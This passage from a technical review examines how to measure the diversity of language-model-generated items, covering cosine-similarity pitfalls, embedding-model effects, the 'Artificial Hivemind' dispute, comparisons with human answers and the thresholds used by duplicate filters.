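so M depends only on the length of the summed embeddings. (This is also why it can't distinguish pool A from pool B.) Some embedding models give all texts a large component in common. Longer texts lie closer to that common direction, so M rises with length even if the content is just as varied.

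A generator whose scenarios grow longer from round to round could therefore appear to be converging. Liu and Shu recommend grouping texts by length, computing similarity within each group, and averaging the results. They warn that subtracting the average embedding and rescaling, a popular correction, can reverse a real effect.

However, length doesn't explain every difference in similarity. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared answers from language models with human answers about a quarter as long. When they cut every answer to at most 500 characters and recomputed Jaccard similarity on four-character runs, the gap between models and people narrowed only from 0.141 to 0.138.

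Whether length itself is the cause is also disputed. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes the effect to pooling, in which a model combines the parts of a text into one embedding, together with shifts of meaning within the text. Its experiments compare texts that repeat one sentence with texts that join several different sentences. If this explanation is right, a scenario with many plot turns is more likely to be affected than an equally long one about a single problem.

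Shared templates also raise similarity. Every CPIG scenario, for example, ends with the same required sentence. Suppose this shared text accounts for a fifth of each embedding's squared length and is orthogonal to the rest. Two scenarios whose remaining text has a similarity of 0.40 would then score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.52. Removing the shared text before computing embeddings avoids this.

People seem to make the same correction automatically. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared its embedding-based measure, DCScore, with the judgements of three people. The rank correlation was about 0.9 in two settings and 0.79 in two others, where more of the texts began with identical content. The judges ignored the shared openings, but the openings still affected the score. CPIG's word lists probably have the opposite effect, since different names and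 places lower the measured similarity of two scenarios with the same plot.

As a pool grows with items from the same generator, M stays about the same on average, but the Vendi score usually rises. For example, half of pool A scores 19 instead of 30, although every pair still has a similarity of 0.40. Nearest-neighbour similarity also rises, because each item has more potential matches. If 5% of a generator's stories are about stolen plants, the chance that one of these stories has another in its pool is 37% in a pool of 10 and 99% in a pool of 100.

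Distinct-n tends to fall as a pool grows, because a larger pool repeats more common phrases. Davey and colleagues had 50 answers per prompt from each model but only about three from people, so they chose a pairwise measure of word overlap instead. Developers should compare pools of equal size, or random samples of equal size drawn from each pool.

The raw similarity values depend most on the embedding model. For random pairs of Reddit comments, Liu and Shu measured a mean similarity of 0.924 with DeBERTa, and 0.520 and 0.111 with BGE and mpnet, which are trained to compare sentences. A value of 0.6 would indicate an unusually similar pair under mpnet but an unusually dissimilar one under DeBERTa, so neither values nor thresholds can be compared across embedding models.

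Embedding models also differ in what they measure. *emb-diversity* (2026), which describes a software tool for measuring diversity, compares about 800 human essays with about 800 generated ones on the same topics. With an embedding model for meaning, the Vendi scores were 89.0 for the human essays and 83.8 for the generated ones. With an embedding model for writing style, they were 3.3 and 1.57. The generated essays were thus clearly less varied than the human ones in style, but only slightly less varied in meaning. The shared topics probably account for much of the variety in meaning in both sets.

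Comparisons made within one embedding model carry over to other embedding models better than raw values. Davey and colleagues calculated the difference between language models and people for every combination of language model and language. When they repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, these differences correlated at 0.92 and 0.93 with the original ones.

### Objections to cosine similarity itself

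Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that cosine similarity can be arbitrary even when a model's predictions are not. They study recommender systems, in which each user and each product has an embedding and the dot product of the two predicts whether the user will like the product. Multiplying one dimension of every product embedding by 3 and dividing the same dimension of every user embedding by 3 leaves the dot products unchanged but can change the cosine similarity between products. For example, two products at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first dimension by 3 moves them to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

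One of the paper's two training methods does not determine this scaling, so an extreme but permissible scale can make every product completely dissimilar to every other. The second method gives unique similarities, but not necessarily the most meaningful ones.

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but do not test any. They suggest, among other remedies, training a model on cosine similarity directly, so the objection is weaker for embedding models trained that way than for models with a different training goal, such as DeBERTa or BERT.

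Cosine can also underestimate the similarity between uses of a frequent word. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used pairs of sentences that contain the same word, which may or may not have the same meaning in both. They counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine between BERT's embeddings of the word exceeded a tuned threshold of 0.8. For the most frequent words, people judged 54% of pairs to have the same meaning, but the cosine rule counted only 25%. This is probably because BERT's embeddings of a frequent word are spread over a larger region, so two uses with the same meaning can be far apart.

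If this also applied to whole items, statements made of everyday words would look more varied than they are. That is uncertain, because the experiments compared individual words and newer embedding models are trained differently. There is also no simple correction. In a second dataset, adding word frequency to cosine similarity raised the explained variance in human ratings only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

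Both papers give reason to check an embedding model before relying on it, but not to abandon cosine similarity. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check, on the grounds that the reliability of cosine similarity depends on the model's geometry.

### How the measures perform in tests

A measure of diversity should give a higher score to the more varied of two sets of texts. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested whether measures do this, using sets of four sentences that language models had written to include given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". GPT-4o rated the variety of each set, and the researchers counted how often each measure agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more varied. Five human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 80.6% of a sample of 70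 pairs.

On sentences from GPT-4-turbo, nearest-neighbour distance agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time, a Vendi score of order 0.5 80.7% and mean cosine similarity 76.9%. Self-BLEU agreed only 48.4% of the time, no better than chance, partly because some sets consisted of nonsense or shuffled words, which rarely overlap. Its agreement was 73.5% on well-formed sentences and 27.6% on the faulty ones. Word-overlap measures also did as well as embeddings on one of two other datasets, so their weakness depends on the material.

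The same study includes a small version of the two-pool example. Replacing two of four sentences with paraphrases of the other two left every sentence with a near-duplicate. Diversity by mean cosine similarity fell by about a quarter, from 26.8 to 20.0, while nearest-neighbour distance fell by 85%, from 20.1 to 3.1. In another version, three sentences were paraphrases of each other and the fourth was different. Compared with the set of two paraphrase pairs, this set's diversity was lower by mean cosine similarity (17.5) but higher by nearest-neighbour distance (9.5), because the fourth sentence had no near-duplicate.

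No measure in the study reliably separated variety from nonsense. Illogical sentences that contained the required words scored 42.0 for diversity by mean cosine similarity, compared with 26.8 for sensible ones. Davey and colleagues saw the same problem in small models, whose answers in some languages became incoherent and therefore looked diverse. One response is to build quality into the score, as *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) does. Another is effective semantic diversity, which counts variety only among outputs that meet a quality standard.

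Larger pools are a harder test for mean pairwise similarity. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) evaluated 21 measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. Their three tasks varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, and how different the topics were. In each task, they checked whether a measure ranked five sets in the right order. Averaged over the tasks, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.82 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Graph entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network, did best at 0.88. Mean pairwise distance did much worse, and Su and colleagues advise against using it at all.

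This is directly relevant to CPIG because the main tests used the same embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The advice may still be too strong, since mean pairwise distance did better with one of two other embedding models, and the benchmark covers single sentences, not 150-word scenarios. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that a sentence-embedding measure separated high-diversity from low-diversity sets of short texts with 89.7% accuracy, judged against human-based labels. Averages seem adequate for detecting large differences between small sets but poor at finding clusters in a large pool.

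To validate diversity measures, Zhu and colleagues generated datasets at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and correlated each measure with temperature. Distinct-n, the Vendi score and DCScore all had correlations of at least 0.97, so the test was too easy to show which of them detects repeated ideas best.

The most relevant test for scenarios is in *Contextual Diversity Measure (CDM) for Controllable Story Generation in Large Language Models* (2026). Susilo, Suominen and Haslum consider scenarios that share a structure but differ in setting. For example, one person does fieldwork in a country that has become a conflict zone, and another does market research in a region that has become an economic hotspot. Both scenarios have the same elements: a person, an activity, a place and what the place has become.

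CDM compares two scenarios slot by slot. It computes an embedding for each phrase and the change from one scenario's phrase to the other's. It then splits the change into a part τ, along the overall shift between the scenarios, and a part ν, at right angles to it, and combines them as

g = ζ [wτ + (1 − w)ν]

where w sets the balance between the two parts (0.5 by default) and ζ stretches the scale. A further formula squeezes g into the range from 0 to 1, and CDM averages the results over all slots and pairs.

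To test CDM, Susilo and colleagues paired each reference scenario with one from a distant field and one from a closely related field. A measure was right if it gave the distant pair the higher score. On about 210 generated cases, the best of the four versions of CDM they tried was right 91.9% of the time, and the weakest 77.6%. Ordinary cosine similarity between whole sentences was right 91.0% of the time, Self-BLEU 86.3% and distinct-2 85.8%. The best version's lead over cosine similarity amounts to one or two cases.

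The paper gives more weight to the gap between distant and close pairs, which was up to 5.5 times larger for CDM than for the best alternative. But CDM's formula deliberately stretches differences, so raw gaps on the two scales aren't comparable. Standardized effect sizes would be comparable, but the paper reports them only for CDM.

CDM can also rise without adding the kind of variety some tests need. If the theft of plants from the community garden became a theft from a hospital pharmacy, the score would rise, even though a test taker could reuse the same solution. That change suits ethics training, where the same dilemma should appear in many professions, but in a creativity test the plot has to change too.

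### A language model as the judge of similarity

Huang and colleagues have a language model rate each pair of items directly. Claude Sonnet 4 gives up to ten points for each of six aspects. Three concern structure: the item's format, its sentence structure and its overlap in wording. The other three concern meaning: shared themes or settings, the meaning of the sentences and their emotional tone. Adding the points gives a structural score S_1 and a semantic score S_2, each out of 30, and the overall similarity is

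S = 0.3 S_1 + 0.7 S_2

The weights are a judgement call, and a developer who cares more about varied phrasing can change them.

The test material was the 36-item questionnaire about close relationships that Kilmen and Bulut also used. One item reads "I am nervous when partners get too close to me", and another describes frustration when a partner is not around enough. Claude gave the pair 16 points for structure, because both sentences link an emotion to a situation, but only 6 for meaning, because the fears are opposite. The overall score is 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 6 = 9. The separate scores show that the items are more alike in structure than in meaning, which a single cosine value would not show.

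Huang and colleagues then checked whether the ratings predict local dependence. They fitted a statistical model to the answers of 35,278 people and calculated the residual correlations between items, which the model did not explain. These had a rank correlation of 0.50 with Claude's ratings, 0.06 with cosine similarity and −0.10 with BLEU.

This comparison doesn't show that Claude's ratings beat embeddings, because the study calculates cosine similarity from word counts, which makes it another measure of overlap in wording. The evidence in favour of Claude's ratings is also weaker because its prompt included the BLEU or cosine values.

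A more serious problem is that the statistical model seems to have included only one trait, while the questionnaire measures two, anxiety and avoidance. All 18 anxiety items have slopes below 0.5, and 17 of the 18 avoidance items have slopes above 1.3, so the fitted trait is essentially avoidance. The other avoidance item, about turning to one's partner for comfort, probably has a low slope because it is missing from the paper's list of reverse-scored items.

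If the statistical model accounts only for avoidance, two anxiety items will have a residual correlation because both measure anxiety. Claude could predict that correlation by recognizing the trait the items target, but the method is meant to capture their incidental content. When Huang and colleagues sorted the items into four clusters by Claude's ratings, two clusters contained only anxiety items and two only avoidance items. Fitting a model with both traits first would give a fairer test.

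The study also simulated adaptive tests, with 2,000 test takers in each of 50 runs. The standard algorithm chose the 20 items expected to give the most information about each person. The constrained versions had to take between three and ten items from each of four similarity clusters. Clusters based on Claude's ratings gave the lowest average bias, 0.029, compared with 0.031 for cosine similarity and 0.033 for both BLEU and the standard algorithm. But they also gave the largest typical error (root mean square error), 0.115, compared with 0.112 for cosine similarity, 0.113 for BLEU and 0.106 for the standard algorithm.

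The differences in bias are tiny. The extra error may have arisen because, with Claude's clusters, at least six of the 20 items had to be anxiety items, which carry little information about the fitted trait. The simulation may also be unable to show the benefit of avoiding repetition. Simulated test takers do not get bored by similar items, and if their answers came from the fitted model, which assumes local independence, similar items could not do any other harm.

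Rating every pair also takes much more computation as a pool grows. The 36 items form 630 pairs, but 1,000 items form 499,500. An embedding model has to process each item only once, so a developer could use embeddings to find the closest pairs and have a language model rate only those.

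## How alike repeated outputs are, and compared with what

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as requests for a metaphor involving time or a motto for a social media page about success. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0, without access to its earlier answers.

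Jiang and colleagues embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and averaged the similarity over all pairs in each pool of 50. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the pools. They compared this with answers to unrelated requests, which had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

Requests with more possible answers produced only slightly more variety. The average similarity was 0.800 for requests that at least one of three human annotators thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest. Paraphrasing a request also had little effect. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to two different wordings.

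Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. These two models come from different companies, but both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for the social media page, which is less surprising because both come from Alibaba.

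Jiang and colleagues also pooled the answers of 25 models to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models. They would all have come from one model if each model gave its own distinct kind of answer, and from about 22 if answers did not differ systematically between models. The result is evidence that the models' answers overlap, but the models are still far from interchangeable.

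### Different ideas in answer to the same request

Any two answers to the same request, whoever wrote them, will look similar when compared with answers to unrelated requests, which share neither topic nor format. A more demanding baseline is the similarity between different ideas that answer the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Critics of the study measured this similarity in the original answers of 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them.

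The critics identified different ideas in two ways. For 50 requests, they used an algorithm to group answers with similar embeddings, then compared answers from different groups. Claude Fable 5 also read 100 answers to each of 15 requests and assigned every answer to one core idea, without using embeddings. The two methods gave similar results, both far above the original baseline.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
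|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | 0.11 | – | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different groups of embeddings | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |

Most of the difference between a similarity of 0.11 and one of 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same request, in the same language and in a chatbot's usual style. Between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas score above 0.8, so a score that high doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

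Some convergence remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues report that 61% of same-model pairs exceeded 0.8 even at a temperature of 2.0 with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, but the ratio is rough because the 61% may be a share of pools rather than pairs. The chart behind it appears to group pools by their average similarity, which is also the basis for the 79%. If every pool averaged 0.81, all of them would exceed 0.8, but many individual pairs would not.

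The stricter baseline could also be too high. It consists entirely of model answers, so if models share a style when writing about a given topic, that style raises the baseline and hides some of the convergence. The critics found that answers to unrelated requests were about as alike when they came from the same model (0.111) as when they came from different models (0.109). Style alone therefore adds almost no similarity across topics, but it could still add some within a topic. Only human answers to the same requests would show whether it does.

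A baseline for different ideas also makes an average easier to interpret. Let s_d be the mean similarity of pairs with different ideas, s_s the mean for pairs with the same idea, and p the share of pairs that have the same idea. The mean pairwise similarity of the pool is then

M = (1 − p) s_d + p s_s

which gives

p = (M − s_d) / (s_s − s_d)

Suppose s_d is 0.70 and s_s is 0.88 (the second figure is invented). A pool with a mean of 0.80 then has p = 0.10/0.18 = 0.56. In such a pool, three quarters of the answers could express one idea and the rest could each express a different one, since 0.75² is about 0.56. If s_d were 0.11 instead, p would be 0.90, and the pool would look almost completely collapsed.

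### "Time is a river"

Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is the metaphor about time. They projected the embeddings of 1,250 answers from 25 models onto two dimensions and reported that the answers "form just two primary clusters", one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver.

A two-dimensional plot of this kind discards most of the information. In the answers that the critics collected from a different set of 43 models, the two plotted dimensions accounted for only 18% of the variance. The number of clusters also depended on the method. Coarse settings gave two clusters, while other methods and settings gave four to 44.

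The critics therefore had Claude Fable 5 read all 2,150 answers and record what each one compares time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of them. The next most common image, a thief, appeared in 4.5%, and images related to weaving in 3.3%. Claude Fable 5 listed 144 different images in total, or 78 without the answers from one model that tended to give a list of metaphors.

The two-cluster description is wrong, but correcting it gives a test developer little reassurance. A generator that put the same plot in 90% of its scenarios would be poor, however many rare plots made up the rest. The rare images are also weaker evidence of variety than their number suggests. Labelling of a second set of 750 answers, from 15 mostly newer models, found 37 different images, but 26 of them appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors.

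Measured similarity also depends on how finely ideas are divided. The river answers in the original data contained 139 different points about time, such as that no moment can be kept. Whether these count as one idea or many depends on the purpose. In a creativity test, two scenarios about theft might call for quite different solutions, so labeling both "theft" could overstate how redundant they are.

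The example may not be typical either. In the critics' data, time was among the least varied of 12 topics. People have also compared time to a river since ancient times, so they might favour the same image. The 90% shows that the models concentrate on one image, but without human answers to the same request, it doesn't show that they do so more than people.

### More varied embeddings without clearly more ideas

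When the sampling method min-p failed to remove the repetition, Jiang and colleagues concluded that a general solution would require changes to training. The critics objected that one method's failure is not evidence about other remedies that leave the model unchanged, especially since human evaluations of min-p show no clear gain in diversity. The critics tested rewording the request on 15 models and 12 topics, with 50 answers for each combination.

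The plain prompt was a request for a metaphor about the topic. Five others added different instructions to be more original, such as to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. The most effective one gave the model the role of a poet known for startling imagery.

The critics measured variety with effective rank, among other scores. Effective rank uses the same entropy formula as the Vendi score but first subtracts the average embedding, so it counts the directions in which answers differ from their average. With the poet prompt, the mean effective rank of a single model's answers rose from 17.4 to 28.9, and that of all 15 models' combined answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Length doesn't explain the increases, because the poet prompt produced the shortest answers.

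The number of ideas rose much less. By Claude Fable 5's labels, the effective number of ideas was 3.3 with the plain prompt and 4.0 with the poet prompt, a difference that was not statistically significant. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the share of answers the model could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%, which makes both comparisons uncertain. With only 12 topics, the test could also have missed a modest real increase in the number of ideas.

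The answers became more spread out here, but much of that could be new wording around familiar ideas. A developer who judged the new prompt by embeddings alone would still report a large improvement. It would be sensible to have someone label the ideas in a sample of items before relying on the embedding score.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits in an appendix. They write that dividing the answers into river and weaver may oversimplify them and that embedding similarity may miss some kinds of variety, and they plan to test more sampling methods. The critics do not dispute the high similarities. In the newer models they tested, outputs from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result.

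### Comparisons with people

Neither the original study nor the critics compared the models with people. The critics tried a small pilot with paid online participants, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Three other studies had human comparison groups, and in all three, people's answers were more varied than the models'.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. The first test asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a fork. The second asks for a chain of up to 20 words in which each follows from the one before, and the third asks for ten words as unrelated as possible. For the main comparison, they kept one model from each of seven companies and measured how much each respondent's full list of answers resembled the others' lists.

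Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared 200 product ideas from GPT-4 with 200 of the ideas from 50 business students who took a course in 2021, before language models were in wide use. The products were meant to appeal to college students and cost under $50.

Davey and colleagues used 390 requests in 13 languages, for which volunteers had already written answers. Their results are the most directly relevant to the hivemind dispute because their study used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

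| Study and task | Same model | Different models | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davey and colleagues: open-ended requests | 0.857 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Wenger and Kenett: unusual uses | – | 0.541 | 0.262 |
| Wenger and Kenett: word chains | – | 0.466 | 0.165 |
| Wenger and Kenett: unrelated words | – | 0.335 | 0.181 |
| Terwiesch and colleagues: product ideas, GPT-4 | 0.414 | – | 0.221 |

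The table shows mean cosine similarities. (Wenger and Kenett report distances, which are 1 minus these values.) The three studies used different embedding models, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

Comparing one model with several people is not quite fair, because a model that answers 50 times is like one person who answers 50 times with no memory of earlier attempts, and that person would probably repeat themselves too. Comparing different models with different people avoids this problem. In Davey and colleagues' data, the gap is then 0.093 instead of 0.200. Different models were more alike than different people in 12 of the 13 languages, all but Basque.

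This smaller gap of 0.093 is also less certain, because the checks with other embedding models, word overlap and shortened answers covered only the same-model gap. Part of the 0.093 could come from the models' longer answers.

Wenger and Kenett controlled the form of the answers more tightly. The models' uses for objects were wordier than people's, so the researchers changed the prompt until the lengths roughly matched. Even among one-word uses, the models' answers were more alike, with a similarity of 0.292 compared with 0.150 for people. The gap also remained in the unrelated-words test, which fixes the format at ten single nouns. Individually, the models' answers scored about as high for originality as people's, so grading them one at a time would not have revealed the overlap.

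Choosing models from different companies barely reduced similarity. On an extended set of ten objects, five Llama models were about as similar to one another (0.559) as the seven unrelated models were (0.555). Asking for bold and original answers and promising a $200 reward lowered the similarity for unusual uses from 0.541 to 0.424, still well above the human score of 0.262. Asking for bland and generic answers also lowered it, to 0.508, so some of the creative prompt's effect may come from having any unusual instruction.

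Terwiesch and colleagues had a language model rephrase all 400 product ideas to check whether the gap in similarity was only a matter of style. Between 80% and 90% of the gap remained, which suggests that GPT-4's ideas themselves were more alike. Half of GPT-4's ideas came from a prompt that included six successful ideas from earlier courses as exemplars. The ideas from this prompt had a slightly higher similarity (0.428) than those written without exemplars (0.414). The increase is small, but its direction would worry a developer who reuses good items as exemplars.

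The same researchers also reanalysed data from three earlier studies. People's responses were more varied than the models' in all three, but the gap differed so much that its size in one task is a poor guide to its size in another. On unusual uses for objects, the similarity was 0.172 for people and 0.190 for GPT-3. For business problems related to recycling and reuse, it was 0.254 for people and 0.465 for GPT-4 with a plain prompt, and up to 0.642 with other prompts.

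Similarity also depends on the model. On the product task, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek R1 all had similarities of about 0.25, close to the students' 0.23. The reasoning model o3-mini had a similarity of 0.51 because it kept proposing desk organizers, so more recent models were not always more varied. All of these models are now old, and current ones could rank quite differently.

Mixing 25 ideas from each of four companies' models gave a similarity of 0.237, not significantly different from the human figure. This seems to contradict the finding that different models give the same answers. About three quarters of the pairs in the mixed pool contain ideas from two different models, and their average similarity works out at about 0.23, the same as for pairs of students.

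The results probably differ because of how the models produced their ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues requested 100 ideas at a time, so a model that had already proposed a desk organizer could use that earlier output to avoid repeating it. Jiang and colleagues collected every answer in a separate run, where each model tends to give its most likely answer. When Terwiesch and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one idea per session, variety fell sharply. Item generators often work in separate runs, as CPIG does, so the results from Jiang and colleagues probably apply to them better, although CPIG also changes the word list in each prompt.

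### Stock words and the long tail

A pool of 50 answers shows what a model prefers but little of what else it can produce. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected enough text to show both, with 1.13 million poems from 16 models. The prompts combined 15 forms, such as the haiku and the sonnet, with 248 topics. For each combination, 19 models each wrote a prompt, so that no single wording would shape the results.

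The word "light" appeared in more than 40% of every model's poems. Other repeated wording was specific to one model family. Gemma 3 used "plea" in 26% to 53% of its poems, depending on model size, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Models from different families could also produce nearly the same phrase. Asked for a haiku about incarceration, an OLMo model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model with "Cold steel walls confine".

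The most common 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of all content-word occurrences, depending on the model, counting each word once per poem. In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, the figure was 25%. The most common 1% of rhymes made up 31% to 50% of all rhyme occurrences for the models and 12% for people.

The true gaps are probably smaller. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and a larger body of text has a larger vocabulary, so the top 1% contains more words and covers more of the text. The human poems were also published work with a different mix of forms and topics. Drawing 1,442 poems from each model, with the same mix as the human collection, would have given a fairer comparison.

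The models still used a wide range of rhymes. Even the one with the fewest used 9,817 different pairs of rhyming words within two lines of each other, so Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy rather than incapable. The study didn't compare what the poems say, so this finding applies only to words and rhymes. It resembles the critics' result for metaphors, where a few were used often and many others rarely.

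If plots follow the same pattern, a larger pool will contain more distinct plots, but also many more repeats. A plot with a 1% chance of appearing in each run has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in a pool of 50 and a 99% chance in a pool of 500. If the most common plot has a 48% share, like the most common metaphor under the plain prompt, the pool of 500 will also contain about 240 versions of it. The most common plots may differ between models for reasons connected with their training, but a larger pool from one model will still consist largely of that model's most common plots.

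### A baseline for an item pool

The best comparison for a generator like CPIG would be a pool of items written by people who were given the same 50 word lists, instructions, length limits and required closing sentence. Any similarity caused by these requirements would then appear in both pools. The comparison should include nearest-neighbour similarity as well as average similarity.

The comparison also depends on how many people wrote the human scenarios. Fifty people who write one scenario each will probably produce more variety than one person who writes fifty. The fifty people are the natural comparison for fifty different models, and the one person for a single model, although a person remembers the earlier scenarios and a model in separate runs has no access to them. A developer deciding whether to replace a small team of item writers should compare the generator with a pool written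 by such a team.

It may be hard to find people who write without a language model's help. Terwiesch and colleagues avoided the problem by using ideas from 2021. Wenger and Kenett compared their participants with older data, mostly from in-person studies, and found similar variety in both. Developers with item banks from before 2022 could use those items for comparison, provided they were written to a similar brief.

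If there are no human-written items to compare against, readers can sort a sample of generated items by plot without seeing any similarity scores. The scores for pairs with different plots then show how similar two items are merely because they answer the same prompt, and can help in choosing a threshold for duplicates. This method can show how many items share a plot, but not whether human writers would have repeated themselves less. It also misses any feature common to all the generated items, such as a gardener called Noah.

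## Duplicate thresholds and what they remove

A duplicate filter uses similarity scores to decide which items stay in a pool. It computes an embedding for each new item, compares it with the embeddings of the items already accepted, and rejects the new item if its closest match is too similar. If A is the set of accepted items and θ is the duplicate threshold, the filter accepts item x when

max_{a ∈ A} cos(x, a) ≤ θ

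An accepted item joins A, and the filter moves on to the next one.

The order of the items affects which ones the filter keeps. Suppose a generator writes three stories, about a thieving neighbour, a thieving cousin and a quarrelsome cousin. The thieving cousin story has a similarity of 0.90 to each of the other two, which have a similarity of 0.70 to each other. With a threshold of 0.85, the filter keeps only the thieving cousin story if it comes first. If either of the others comes first, the filter keeps both of them and drops the thieving cousin story. Sorting the items by quality beforehand ensures that the filter keeps the better of two similar items, but not that it keeps the largest number of ideas.

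Other rules give different results with the same threshold. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared each new research idea with every earlier one, including those already counted as duplicates. If the thieving cousin story comes second, this rule also rejects the quarrelsome cousin story, because it resembles the thieving cousin story, which was already rejected. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) linked all pairs of product ideas above the threshold and counted each group of linked ideas as one concept, so the three stories would count as one. CPIG's filter deleted every item with a match above 0.95. With a threshold of 0.85, it would delete all three stories.

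These methods differ more on longer chains. If each of 100 stories is too similar only to the one before and the one after, and they are processed in that order, a filter that compares each story only with accepted ones keeps every other story, 50 in all. Comparing each story with all earlier ones, including those rejected, keeps only the first. Linking merges all 100 into a single concept, although the two ends may have nothing in common. Pruning methods that analyse the whole network of links can choose more carefully which items to remove.

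### Cut-offs in use

Published cut-offs mostly lie between 0.80 and 0.95. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) has the highest in the table below. It generated scenarios in which an AI agent might reveal private information while writing a message. *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era* (Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge, 2025) compared generated questions for a medical exam. *NexForge* (Zhao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) generated tasks for training AI agents in command-line and office work.

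| Study | Cut-off | Embedding model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamber and colleagues | 0.95 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Remove near-duplicate scenarios |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.90 | BioBERT and PubMedBERT | Label two exam questions as near-duplicates |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.85 | Not named in the audit | Check a finished pool of scenarios |
| Si and colleagues | 0.80 | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Remove and count repeated research ideas |
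| Deng and colleagues | 0.80 | Universal Sentence Encoder | Count distinct product ideas |

The studies used different embedding models, so the table doesn't show which cut-offs are stricter. The studies' purposes also differ. A developer who deletes items automatically has reason to set a high cut-off, while one who only flags pairs for a human reader can use a lower one. Wang and colleagues use a graded scale, adapted from earlier research, which they describe as a rough guide. At 0.90 or above, they advise removing or rewriting one of the two questions, and between 0.80 and 0.89 they recommend expert review. They label similarity from 0.65 to 0.79 "high" and say it may call for minor revisions.

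### The same exam questions under two embedding models

Their study also shows how much the choice of embedding model matters. The American Board of Family Medicine, which certifies family doctors, wanted to know whether outsiders could use a language model to write questions close to those on its exam. The naive prompt gave GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash only a public description of a clinical activity and a request for a question in the exam's style. The detail-guided prompt, used only with GPT-4o, added the board's confidential writing guidelines, its detailed exam plan and real questions as examples. Each combination of model and prompt produced ten questions on each of four topics, for 120 naive and 40 guided questions.

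Claude's ten naive questions on high blood pressure had an average pairwise similarity of 0.93 measured with BioBERT and 0.98 with PubMedBERT, so the average pair was a near-duplicate on the paper's own scale. Five of the 12 sets of naive questions averaged at least 0.90 with PubMedBERT, but only this one did with BioBERT. Both embedding models specialize in medical text and scored the same questions, so a developer who switched between them without changing the cut-off would remove very different numbers of items.

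Detailed instructions and real exemplars made little difference to the variety of the questions, although ten questions on each of four topics is a small test. GPT-4o wrote all the guided questions, and their average similarity was 0.71 with BioBERT and 0.83 with PubMedBERT. Its naive questions averaged about 0.74 and 0.83. The averages for all the naive questions are higher, at 0.77 and 0.87, but they include questions written by Claude and Gemini.

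Wang and colleagues focused more on the similarity between naive and guided questions, which averaged 0.56 with BioBERT and 0.70 with PubMedBERT. They checked whether this average exceeded 0.65 for each of the 12 combinations of model and topic. In their tables, three combinations did with BioBERT and nine did with PubMedBERT, but the text gives the PubMedBERT count as seven in one place and eight in another.

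They attribute the highest values to narrow topics, such as high blood pressure, that allow only a limited number of questions. Another explanation is that the two prompts didn't always cover the same subject. For high blood pressure, the public description and the exam topic were almost identical. For vaccination, the nearest public description was a general check-up for a healthy adult, and the similarity was below 0.50 for all three models. Average similarity is also a poor guide to exam security, because one naive question that closely matches a real one is a problem even if the other 99 pairs are unrelated.

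### What a clean audit shows

After removing near-duplicates, developers often check the finished pool and report that none remain. Zhao and colleagues audited 5,600 scenarios and found no exact copies and no pair with a similarity above 0.85; the highest was 0.837. Their system had already used the same embedding model to reject new scenarios that were too similar to accepted ones. The audit therefore confirms that the filter worked, but it does not measure how often the generator repeated itself, or any repetition that this embedding model doesn't detect.

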